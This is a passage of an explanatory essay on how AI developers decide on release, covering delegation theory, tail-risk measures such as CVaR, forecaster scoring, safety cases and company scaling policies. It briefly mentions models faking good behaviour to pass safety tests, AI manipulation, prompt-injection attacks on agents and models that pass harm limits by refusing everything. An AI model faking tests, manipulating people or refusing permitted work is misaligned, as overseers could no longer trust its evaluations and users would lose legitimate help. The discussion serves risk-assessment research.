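Much less is necessary if the decisions are limited. In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will soon have to accept or reject a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. She doesn't yet know x. Her adviser will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. She believes the adviser is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain after a forecast of 60% and certainly stay dry after one of 40%. If x is 0.5, the adviser will accept the bet exactly when it is going to rain. If x is 0.9, the adviser will always reject it, but so would she without the forecast. She can therefore let the adviser decide at any x and never expect to do worse. They can still disagree, because at x = 0.9 she would want to accept the bet if she heard the forecast of 60%.

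A person rarely knows exactly which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues have her estimate how likely each one is, then add up the expected losses from her own mistakes and, separately, from the system's. If both face the same decisions, she should delegate when the system's total is no higher than hers. This resembles weighting the judges' losses by how often each cost ratio occurs, except that the system may now make mistakes because its objectives differ from hers.

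Better information does not always make up for different values. In another of the examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or walk away with nothing. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it. Bob has learned one of the two amounts that the box does not contain. If he shared her values, his choices would bring her 2.33 on average. But he values each amount at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. His choices then bring her only 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision and get 2.

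Delegating to someone with a conflict of interest can still be worthwhile if they have access to better options. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and can average 0.67 per box if she chooses sensibly. Bob has access to those three and two better ones, and can average 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept a fee of 1 per box.

The theorems assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and maximize expected utility, which may not be true of AI systems. Herrmann and colleagues argue that universal trust would be even harder to justify for systems whose aims are obscure. That seems right, but obscure aims also make limited delegation harder to assess, since the person has to predict how the system will behave in the decisions she hands over. She also has to predict which decisions those will be. An AI system may have options people lack, such as sophisticated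 manipulation, and may face situations they never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A test based on decisions people already face would leave these out, so a system could do well at every cost ratio tested and still be a bad choice.

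## The case for measuring the worst failures

The cost-loss table contains a single L, so it treats all harmful responses as equally damaging. But the damage varies widely, and the worst failures may be too rare to change a failure rate noticeably. Some researchers therefore think that release should depend on the worst outcomes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument, saying that alignment research must limit both the probability and the size of worst-case outcomes, and that the mean leaves out what matters most when losses have a long tail (a small chance of a very large loss). The paper's model is nuclear safety, where regulators require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of the remaining uncertainty, rather than approving a reactor because its expected outcome is good.

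### Four ways to measure a tail

Let X be the loss from one use of an AI system. The u-quantile of X, q(u), is the smallest value that X stays at or below with probability at least u. If q(0.95) is $100, at least 95% of uses cause a loss of $100 or less.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | q(1) | The largest loss that can occur |
| High quantile | q(u), with u close to 1 | The loss at which the worst cases begin |
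| CVaR | (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to 1 | The mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases |
| Spectral risk measure | ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, from u = 0 to 1 | A mean of all losses that can give worse ones more weight |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which banks also call expected shortfall. The weight φ(u) in the last row is never negative, never falls as u rises, and integrates to 1.

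Acerbi (2001) introduced spectral risk measures in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* so that investors could express their aversion to risk through their choice of the weights φ. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), which applies these measures to language models, notes that equal weights give the expected loss. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes, and zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* treats maximum loss as the limiting case, with all the weight on the worst outcome.

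A quantile does not belong to this family because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse. Acerbi objects that an investor who relies on a quantile cares where the worst losses begin but not how large they are. Quantiles can also mislead when risks are combined. If two independent tools each cause a loss of 100 in 4% of uses, each has a 95% quantile of zero and would pass any limit on that quantile. A task that uses both has a 7.8% chance of a loss, so its 95% quantile is 100. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a combination is never more than the sum of its parts' CVaRs. In this example, CVaR at the 5% level is 80 for each tool and about 103 for the task.

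### Tail limits on release

A developer can use a tail metric as a limit and reject any system that exceeds it, however good the system's average score. In *SHARP*, Abhishek and colleagues call a model admissible if its CVaR, the average harm over its worst 5% of prompts, is at most a tolerance τ. The harm scores in *SHARP* only compare models and do not estimate real damage, so a developer needs some other basis for choosing τ. Abhishek and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can score low by refusing to answer. A model that refused every request might pass any such limit, so the limit works best as a first filter, with a measure of usefulness to choose among the models that pass.

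*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of each action by an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each task has a budget for safety costs. Before each step, the method samples possible results, estimates their costs and computes the tail risk with a spectral risk measure that gives the highest costs the most weight. It then compares the tail risk with the remaining budget. For example, if the budget is 10 and earlier steps have used 7, a step with a tail risk of 4 exceeds the remaining 3, even if its average cost is only 0.5.

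With this method, the success rate of direct attacks on an agent built on Llama3-70B fell from 87.75% to 43.5%. The success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads fell from 45.5% to 13.95%. These are large improvements, but they don't show whether the worst failures became rarer.

A third kind of limit applies to harms that nobody can price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake, from those without one, such as a severe clinical error. Priced failures enter the expected cost. For each kind of unpriced failure, the developer sets a maximum probability per request, then compares net value only among the systems that meet every limit. A higher net value therefore can't compensate for exceeding a limit. Each limit is equivalent to a quantile limit, because keeping the probability of a loss above x at or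 below ε is the same as keeping the (1 − ε)-quantile of the loss at or below x.

### Counting errors and weighing losses

Arguments for tail metrics often combine two independent claims. The first is that an evaluator should weight each error by the loss it causes instead of just counting errors. The second is that the evaluator should look at the worst cases instead of averaging over all cases.

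Consider two hypothetical models. Model A makes an error in 2% of uses, and each error costs 1. Model B makes an error that costs 1 in only 0.1% of uses, but once in 100,000 uses it fails in a way that costs 10,000. Their error rates are

A: 0.02

B: 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101

and their expected losses per use are

A: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

B: 0.001 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.101

B looks about twenty times better by error rate and about five times worse by expected loss. Both figures are averages over all uses, so the reversal comes entirely from weighing the losses. Looking only at the worst 5% of uses does not change the verdict in either case:

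| | All uses | Worst 5% of uses | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error counts as 1 | A 0.02, B 0.00101 | A 0.4, B 0.0202 | B |
| Each error counts at its cost | A 0.02, B 0.101 | A 0.4, B 2.02 | A |

The claim that averages hide rare disasters is therefore true of error rates but not of expected loss. About 99% of B's expected loss comes from its one severe kind of failure. A short test would probably miss that failure, but a CVaR calculated from the same test would miss it too.

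High quantiles are a poor basis for the release decision in this example. The 95% quantile is zero for both models. The 99% quantile is 1 for A but zero for B, because B's severe failures are much rarer than 1 in 100. A developer who set a limit of 0.5 on the 99% quantile would reject A and release B.

The same reversal can occur in tests of a defence. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, while episodes at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to prove that the defence made severe failures more likely, but they are good reason not to judge it by the attack success rate alone.

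### When CVaR is only expected loss

The two CVaR figures in the table, 0.4 and 2.02, are exactly 20 times the expected losses. This happens because both models fail in fewer than 5% of uses. A's worst 5% of uses contain all its errors, which are 2% of uses, and another 3% that cost nothing. In general, if failures are rarer than the tail fraction α and all other uses cost nothing,

CVaR = expected loss/α

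Most serious failures of AI systems occur in far fewer than 5% of uses. If all of each model's losses fall within its worst 5% of uses, the CVaR of those uses is 20 times the model's expected loss, so CVaR ranks models exactly as expected loss does. An evaluator who reports it may wrongly believe that it adds caution.

Spectral risk measures have the same limitation when φ is nearly constant over the range where failures occur. With φ(u) = 2u, the worst outcome has twice the average weight. A then scores 0.0396 and B scores 0.202, each almost exactly twice its expected loss.

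CVaR can differ meaningfully from the mean when losses are common and vary in size. In *SHARP*, which gives every response a graded harm score, the worst 5% of prompts account for about half of one model's total harm and a fifth of another's.

The equation above also depends on the right definition of CVaR. Papers often define it as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. This shortcut fails when many cases have the same loss. A's 95% quantile is zero and every use costs at least zero, so the shortcut averages over all uses and returns 0.02 instead of 0.4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a version that works for any distribution. With q as the (1 − α)-quantile,

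CVaR = [E(X; X > q) + q × (α − P(X > q))]/α

where E(X; X > q) is the part of the expected loss that comes from losses above q. The second term fills up the rest of the worst fraction α with cases at the quantile itself. For A it is zero, which leaves 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

### When a tail metric adds something

One reason to look beyond expected loss is that some people would accept a higher average loss to avoid a disaster. Model C is like Model B, except that its severe failures occur only once in a million uses. Its expected loss is 0.011 per use, so it does better than Model A on average. The table compares them for a single use and for a release with 10,000 independent uses.

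| | Expected loss | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A, one use | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| C, one use | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| A, 10,000 uses | 200 | About 230 |
| C, 10,000 uses | 110 | About 2,000 |

For a single use, C has a lower expected loss and a lower CVaR than A, but for the whole release A has the lower CVaR. A's total loss is almost certain to be close to 200, because its many small errors average out. C's total loss will probably be about 10, but there is a 1% chance that it exceeds 10,000. Choosing A means accepting an extra 90 in expected loss to avoid that chance. A cautious developer might reasonably do so, but she would see the reason only if the evaluator calculated CVaR for the whole release. For single uses, A would have the lower CVaR only if the tail fraction were below 1.1%.

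Severe failures may also come in clusters, since an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Over 10,000 uses, B has an expected loss of 1,010 and a CVaR of about 11,000. If its severe failures always came ten at a time, at the same overall rate, its expected loss would stay the same but its CVaR would rise to about 20,000.

Compounding is another reason to measure the worst failures. An AI agent that manages an investment account might gain 10% in nine months out of ten but lose 60% in the tenth. Its average return would be 3% a month, yet after 100 months, ten of them bad, the account would hold 56% of the original money (1.1⁹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰). A limit on the worst monthly losses would rule this agent out. So would averaging growth on a logarithmic scale, which gives about −0.6% a month and fits the problem more exactly because it accounts for compounding.

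Irreversible harm is also a reason to measure the worst failures, because later successes can't make up for it. The estimate of the loss should account for much of this by including everything the failure would make impossible afterwards. A limit on tail risk is useful if the developer doubts that estimate, or if the people at risk have not agreed to have their risk judged by a long-run average.

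The last reason is that some harms may be morally or legally unacceptable whatever the benefits. In that case, the limits in *RADE* are more appropriate than a price on harm. But a limit still implies something about price. If a developer spends one cent per request to reduce the probability of a severe harm from two in a million to one in a million, it pays $10,000 for each harm it prevents. A limit per request also ignores the scale of use. The developer can manage both problems by setting the limit for the whole release and calculating the cost of meeting it.

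Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give another argument for measuring tails. They object to a common training method that limits the expected value of a harmfulness score, because very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. If a very safe response scores −1 and a dangerous one scores 99, a model that gives 99 safe responses for each dangerous one has an average of zero. The objection is correct for such a scale. But a polite answer to one user does not repair the damage from an answer to another, so an evaluator can score all harmless responses at zero, which meets the objection without a tail metric.

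Chaudhary and colleagues first train a model on all of its responses, then gradually concentrate on the worst ones. In tests on film reviews and toxic comments with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J, the improvement over ordinary training was largest on the riskiest prompts. The early training on all responses matters because the model also has to learn what a good response looks like.

All these uses of CVaR require a value for α, and there is no agreed rule for choosing it. *SHARP* uses 5%, while the Basel 3 rules for banks use 2.5%. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that one value could suit every application. They suggest a small α for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. They trained a single model that lets the operator change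 α without retraining. Building α into some of the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

A tail metric measures how badly a system behaves, but the people and programs that forecast risk should not be judged only by how they did when disaster struck. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging them this way rewards whoever always predicts disaster.

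They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knew the first part and used it as the forecast. The unconditional forecaster always forecast the overall average, zero. The extremist also knew the first part but added 2.5 to every forecast, when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. The table gives each forecaster's mean absolute error, where lower is better.

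| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best at predicting extreme outcomes. When outcomes are easy to predict, the perfect forecaster is also the best at predicting extreme ones, so the problem is greatest where knowledge is poor.

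Finley's tornado forecasts are a simpler example. On the 51 occasions when a tornado occurred, Finley was right 28 times, while someone who always forecast a tornado would have been right every time. But that comparison leaves out the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, when the same person would always have been wrong. Similarly, an AI evaluator who calls every new model dangerous will look prescient if people check the record only after a disaster.

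In public discussion, people often judge forecasters by whether they predicted a disaster. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the scientists convicted in 2012 over failing to warn of the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A higher court acquitted them three years later.

The effect appears in real forecasts too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When judged only on quarters with extreme inflation, all four seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

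Giving disasters extra weight, without ignoring the other cases, causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true probability of harm is 10% and the evaluator counts the Brier score nine times over whenever harm occurs. The forecaster then does best by reporting

(9 × 0.1)/(9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 50%

so the score is no longer proper. It is safe, however, to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. An evaluator can take all the releases that a forecaster called dangerous and check how many of them caused harm.

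### Scores weighted towards high thresholds

A better way to emphasize extremes is to weight the questions, not the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability F(z) that the loss will be at most z, for every possible z. Each z is a threshold with its own yes-or-no question, which the Brier score can mark. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score adds up these marks:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

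Here y is the loss that occurred, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. An evaluator interested in large losses sets w(z) to 1 above some threshold r and to 0 below it. The weights do not depend on the outcome, so the score includes every case and penalizes false predictions of disaster. The score is proper for any non-negative weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two questions, whether a system will cause more than $10 million of harm in a year and whether it will cause more than $100 million. The true probabilities are 2% and 1%. A forecaster who gives those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.03 a year, while one who always gives 90% for both has an average penalty of 1.6. Similarly, in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score that used only thresholds above 1.64, where the largest 5% of outcomes begin, ranked the perfect forecaster first (0.018)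 and the extremist last (0.575).

Weighting is only a partial remedy. The weighted score barely separated the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019). Lerch and colleagues also tested whether weighting makes it easier to detect which of two forecasters is better, and generally found little or no gain. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson partly explains this finding. It identifies the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions, and comparing unweighted log scores comes close to that test.

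Very high thresholds create a worse problem, because the data may contain no losses above them. The score then favours whoever gave the lowest probability. Suppose one forecaster correctly puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% per release and another puts it at 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that 100 releases pass without a catastrophe, in which case the second forecaster scores better. This bias towards complacency is the opposite of the bias towards alarmism that comes from judging forecasters only on disasters that happened.

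### What scores cannot detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that some of these difficulties would remain even with unlimited data. Their first result implies that no score can reliably reward a forecaster for stating the true maximum loss. For a system whose maximum loss is 1, such a score would have to give a forecast of 1 a better expected score than a forecast of 10,000. If the system also had a tiny chance of a loss of 10,000, its true maximum would be 10,000, but the expected scores would change only slightly. If that chance were small enough, the forecast of 1 would still have the better expected score, even though it would now be wrong.

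Asking for the whole distribution of losses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Model A never loses more than 1, and a forecast adds a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10,000 to its true distribution. The forecast overstates the maximum loss by a factor of 10,000, but its expected log loss is only about a billionth higher than that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule has this weakness, and that it also applies to measures of how quickly a distribution's tail thins out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the result to classes of scoring rules, so using many scores at once does not avoid the weakness.

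High quantiles and CVaR are less extreme than the worst possible outcome and easier to score. A quantile has proper scores of its own. CVaR has none, but an evaluator can score a forecast of it together with a forecast of the quantile where the tail begins. *Murphy Diagrams* (Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues, 2017) compares such pairs of forecasts for daily American and German share returns, and finds that a model using price movements within each day tended to beat two simpler ones. An evaluator who wants a forecast of severe AI harm should therefore ask for a quantile and a CVaR rather than the worst possible outcome.

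Another approach is to check tail calibration, which is whether forecasts of extreme events match how often and how severely those events occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but unreliable about extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests measuring tail miscalibration separately and adding it to the score used to train a forecasting model. That is feasible for strong winds or heavy rain, where the records contain many extreme events, but hardly for catastrophic harm from AI systems.

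## The case for judgement over any single metric

Failure rates, net benefit and CVaR all reduce an evaluation to one number. Some researchers think no such number should decide a release alone, for two reasons. People disagree about how bad the possible outcomes are, so no formula can weigh them in a way that everyone accepts. And much of the relevant evidence isn't a test score. Nobody can directly measure how many criminals would bother to misuse a system, or how well its developer would respond to a new kind of attack. On this view, the evaluator should present an argument that uses numbers where they exist and judgement elsewhere.

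### How a safety case combines evidence

Engineers in defence and other safety-critical fields have long written such arguments, called safety cases, and regulators often base approvals on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to cover a given application in a given environment. The paper describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to base the argument on the model's safeguards instead.

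Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of the second kind. This is the full paper behind the UK AI Security Institute's proposal for safeguard thresholds. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not increase a class of risks above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices, people with little expertise and less than $30,000, along one particular route to large-scale harm.
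- The risk from that route stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

The second claim rests on many smaller ones, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those that real attackers would make | Expert assessment |
| The red-teamers are more competent than novice attackers and as well motivated | Hiring for skill, large payments for success, no shares in the company |
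| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | An argument that models can't yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests |
| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Expert assessment |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written procedures |

Only part of the case is arithmetic. The uplift model estimates the extra damage that the assistant would cause in a year:

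uplift = a × D × ∫ (p₁(t) − p₀(t)) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt. After time t, the chance of success is p₁(t) with the safeguarded assistant and p₀(t) without any assistant.

The safeguards work by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs 100 requests to reach a 6% chance of success, which takes 20 days at five requests a day. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches 6% after 50 days, and many people will have given up by then.

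Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year, that each success does $100 million of damage, and that the average chance of success is 1% with no assistant, 6% with an unprotected one and 2% with a safeguarded one. The unprotected assistant then adds $100 million of expected damage a year and the safeguarded one adds $20 million. If T is $25 million, the developer can release only the safeguarded version. But if each success does $200 million of damage, even that version adds $40 million, which exceeds T. Experts may have very little data for estimating a and D, and the added damage is proportional to both.

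A safety case is also less certain than the claims it depends on. If it needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Clymer and colleagues respond by making each estimate conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. But overstating each of four multiplied inputs by a factor of two makes the final estimate 16 times too high. They acknowledge that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that this kind of case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

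A critic can attack the written argument one claim at a time, which is an advantage over a score. For example, the claim that models can't reliably fake good behaviour dates from May 2025, so anyone reusing the argument for the much stronger models of late 2026 would need new evidence for that claim.

### What the threshold does

The threshold T determines what the developer has to prove in the safety case. In the cost-loss model, a developer should protect when the expected loss pL exceeds the cost C. T is a limit on expected harm, so it plays the same role as C. A developer who sets T at $25 million is acting as if withholding the assistant for a year would cost $25 million. By the cost-loss rule, this limit is far too strict if people would lose $500 million in benefits, and far too lax if they would lose $1 million.

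T also applies after release. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead so it has time to act before the risk passes T. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards, using illustrative figures, and found that the risk took three months to reach the threshold. A month would be enough in that case, but not if an attacker could do the harm within days.

A safety case cannot justify the threshold it is meant to meet. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, argue that developers have confused setting a threshold with showing that a system meets it. They write that a safety case should do only the latter, and that the threshold must come from a separate judgement about how much risk society will accept. They object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it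 stood in early 2025, derived a target for robustness from a safety case.

Their example of thresholds that engineers know beforehand is the Safety Integrity Levels used for safety-critical systems. At the lowest of the four levels, a protective system must reduce risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and at the highest by 10,000 to 100,000. The safeguards in the calculation above reduced the added risk from $100 million to $20 million, a factor of five, so they would fall short of even the lowest level. Clymer and colleagues keep T separate from the argument, but they suggest it might come from the developer's own safety framework, in which case the developer would control both T and the argument.

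### Who bears the costs and who sets them

A developer that delays a release loses sales and may fall behind its competitors. If it releases a dangerous system, most of the victims will probably be other people. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $20 million and users $30 million in lost benefits. It would prevent a possible $1 billion harm, of which the developer would bear $100 million through lawsuits and lost business. The cost-loss ratio is 50/1,000, or 5%, for society as a whole and 20/100, or 20%, for the developer alone. If the probability of harm is 10%, the developer gains by releasing, although society would do better to wait.

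The developer's ratio is four times society's because the developer bears 40% of the cost but only 10% of the loss. The bias would reverse if the developer bore a larger share of the loss than of the cost, as might happen with a very useful product and strict liability laws.

A company's legal form can require it to consider other people's losses when it makes release decisions. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty does not specify how much weight those losses should get.

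People may also disagree about L even when they agree on what would happen. Khlaaf and Myers West discuss a distinction drawn by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Under what Starr called an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, even though both add up to the same number of days. For catastrophes, people also have to decide how to value deaths and whether to count future generations, and no market price settles these questions.

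Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should quantify the risks and society's representatives should decide which are acceptable. The cost-loss model divides the work similarly, in that forecasters supply p and users supply C and L. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and safety organizations have taken over deciding which risks are acceptable because governments have not agreed on acceptable levels. They write mainly about military systems, where they think talk of an arms race with China has served to justify lower safety standards.

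Calculating a risk gives nobody the authority to impose it on others, and older risk thresholds may not provide that authority either. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. If a single AI system exposed a country of 300 million people to that risk, it could cause 30,000 deaths a year, which no legislature would knowingly accept.

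Governments have started to regulate AI safety, partly by building on companies' own frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A developer that waits for an official figure still has to decide whether to release its next model, and either choice implies some view of the downsides.

### When rough bounds are enough

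Disagreement about costs matters only if it changes the decision. For a probability of harm p and a cost of protection C, the decision flips when the preventable loss is

L = C/p

Suppose a delay costs $20 million. The developer thinks the harm would amount to $1 billion, and its strongest critic thinks $100 billion.

| Probability of harm | Loss at which the decision flips | Developer's choice at $1 billion | Critic's choice at $100 billion |
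|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | Delay | Delay |
| 1% | $2 billion | Release | Delay |
| 0.1% | $20 billion | Release | Delay |
| 0.01% | $200 billion | Release | Release |

Although their cost estimates differ by a factor of 100, they agree on the decision whenever the probability is above 2% or below 0.02%. Between those limits, their different cost estimates lead them to different decisions, and more testing will settle the dispute only if it moves the probability outside that range.

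A middle option often makes exact cost estimates less important. In the earlier example, restrictions cost $5 million and prevented 80% of the harm, while holding the system back cost $20 million and prevented all of it. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% and the harm would cost L. Restricted release is cheaper than full release when 0.8 × 1% × L exceeds $5 million, or L is above $625 million. Holding back is cheaper than restricted release when the expected harm that restrictions don't prevent, 0.2 × 1% × L, exceeds the extra $15 million, or L is above $7.5 billion. Anyone whose estimate of L falls between these two figures, a twelvefold range, should choose restricted release.

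The same method works with the rule that combines a loss ratio with prior odds. With even prior odds and 520 clean requests, the decision changes from release to delay when an unsafe release is about 14 times as bad as a needless delay. A regulator who can't say whether the right figure is 50 or 500 can still conclude that the developer should wait.

This reply to the dispute over costs has limits. The probability may be as uncertain as the loss. If p is known only to be between 0.1% and 5%, the flip point could be anywhere from $400 million to $20 billion. Bounds also fail if someone won't put an upper limit on L. A person who regards human extinction as an infinite loss must accept any finite cost to reduce its probability even slightly. The rule then gives the same answer for almost every system, so it can't help anyone choose among them.

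### What company frameworks require

Developers' frameworks generally connect a level of capability with a list of protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for them, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI. In the template, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a human expert eight hours. Testers can measure that fairly directly. A model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons when it makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can test this directly, so developers have to judge from substitute tests. Neither threshold includes the cost of the required protections, although whoever chose it presumably had some idea of that cost.

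Anthropic's framework has moved further towards overall judgement. According to GovAI, the original version set capability levels and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

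Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, someone at the company expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and added that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports with external review.

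In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the benefits of its work as a frontier AI company and made an overall "risk-benefit determination". This is closer to the cost-loss model than a capability threshold is, because it considers what society would lose if the company held back. But it also means the company is judging the value of its own existence, and few people would trust any company to do that impartially.

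Some release decisions rely on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had already received that rating, and showed no new worrying tendencies. METR's template also has a category for models that are similarly safe or safer. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but a mistake about the first model carries over to the later ones.

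### Protecting against a danger that nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could do so. METR reports that OpenAI and Google took the same precautionary approach to biological risk with ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

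A developer's decision whether to add protections indicates how it weighs their cost against the loss they could prevent. Protection is worthwhile only if the cost-loss ratio is no higher than the probability of harm. If a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and adds protections, it is acting as if its ratio is at most 10%. If it released an earlier model without them when it put the chance at 2%, its ratio is presumably at least 2%. If developers published their probabilities, outsiders could narrow the range further with each new decision.

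How much worse the policy implies a missed danger is than an unnecessary protection depends on what counts as ruling a danger out, because "We could not rule it out" gives no probability. If ruling it out means getting the probability below 1%, the policy implies that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary protection. If the cutoff is one in 10,000, a missed danger is 9,999 times as bad.

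A low ratio may only mean that the protection is cheap. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and prevent half of a $2 billion harm, while holding the model back costs $500 million and prevents all of it. The ratio for the safeguards is $10 million to $1 billion, or 1%. Holding the model back costs another $490 million and prevents the other $1 billion, a ratio of 49%. A developer could therefore, without contradiction, add safeguards at a 1% chance of harm and still release the model at 40%. The three companies' precautions are good evidence that they thought the safeguards worth the price, but little evidence of when they would give up a release.

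### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared a threshold met because of what it expected to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's policy has two tests for AI that automates AI research. The first is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

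On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its general pace of development and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

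Acting on expectation makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. A road authority also has to grit before ice forms, but it has a probability of ice to act on. Anthropic published no probability of a doubling, and it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

METR had examined the company's progress shortly before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. An estimate based on a combined benchmark score was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR attributed roughly 80% of the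 speed-up to AI, also a subjective estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

When estimates vary this much, it matters little whether the best one is just above or just below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

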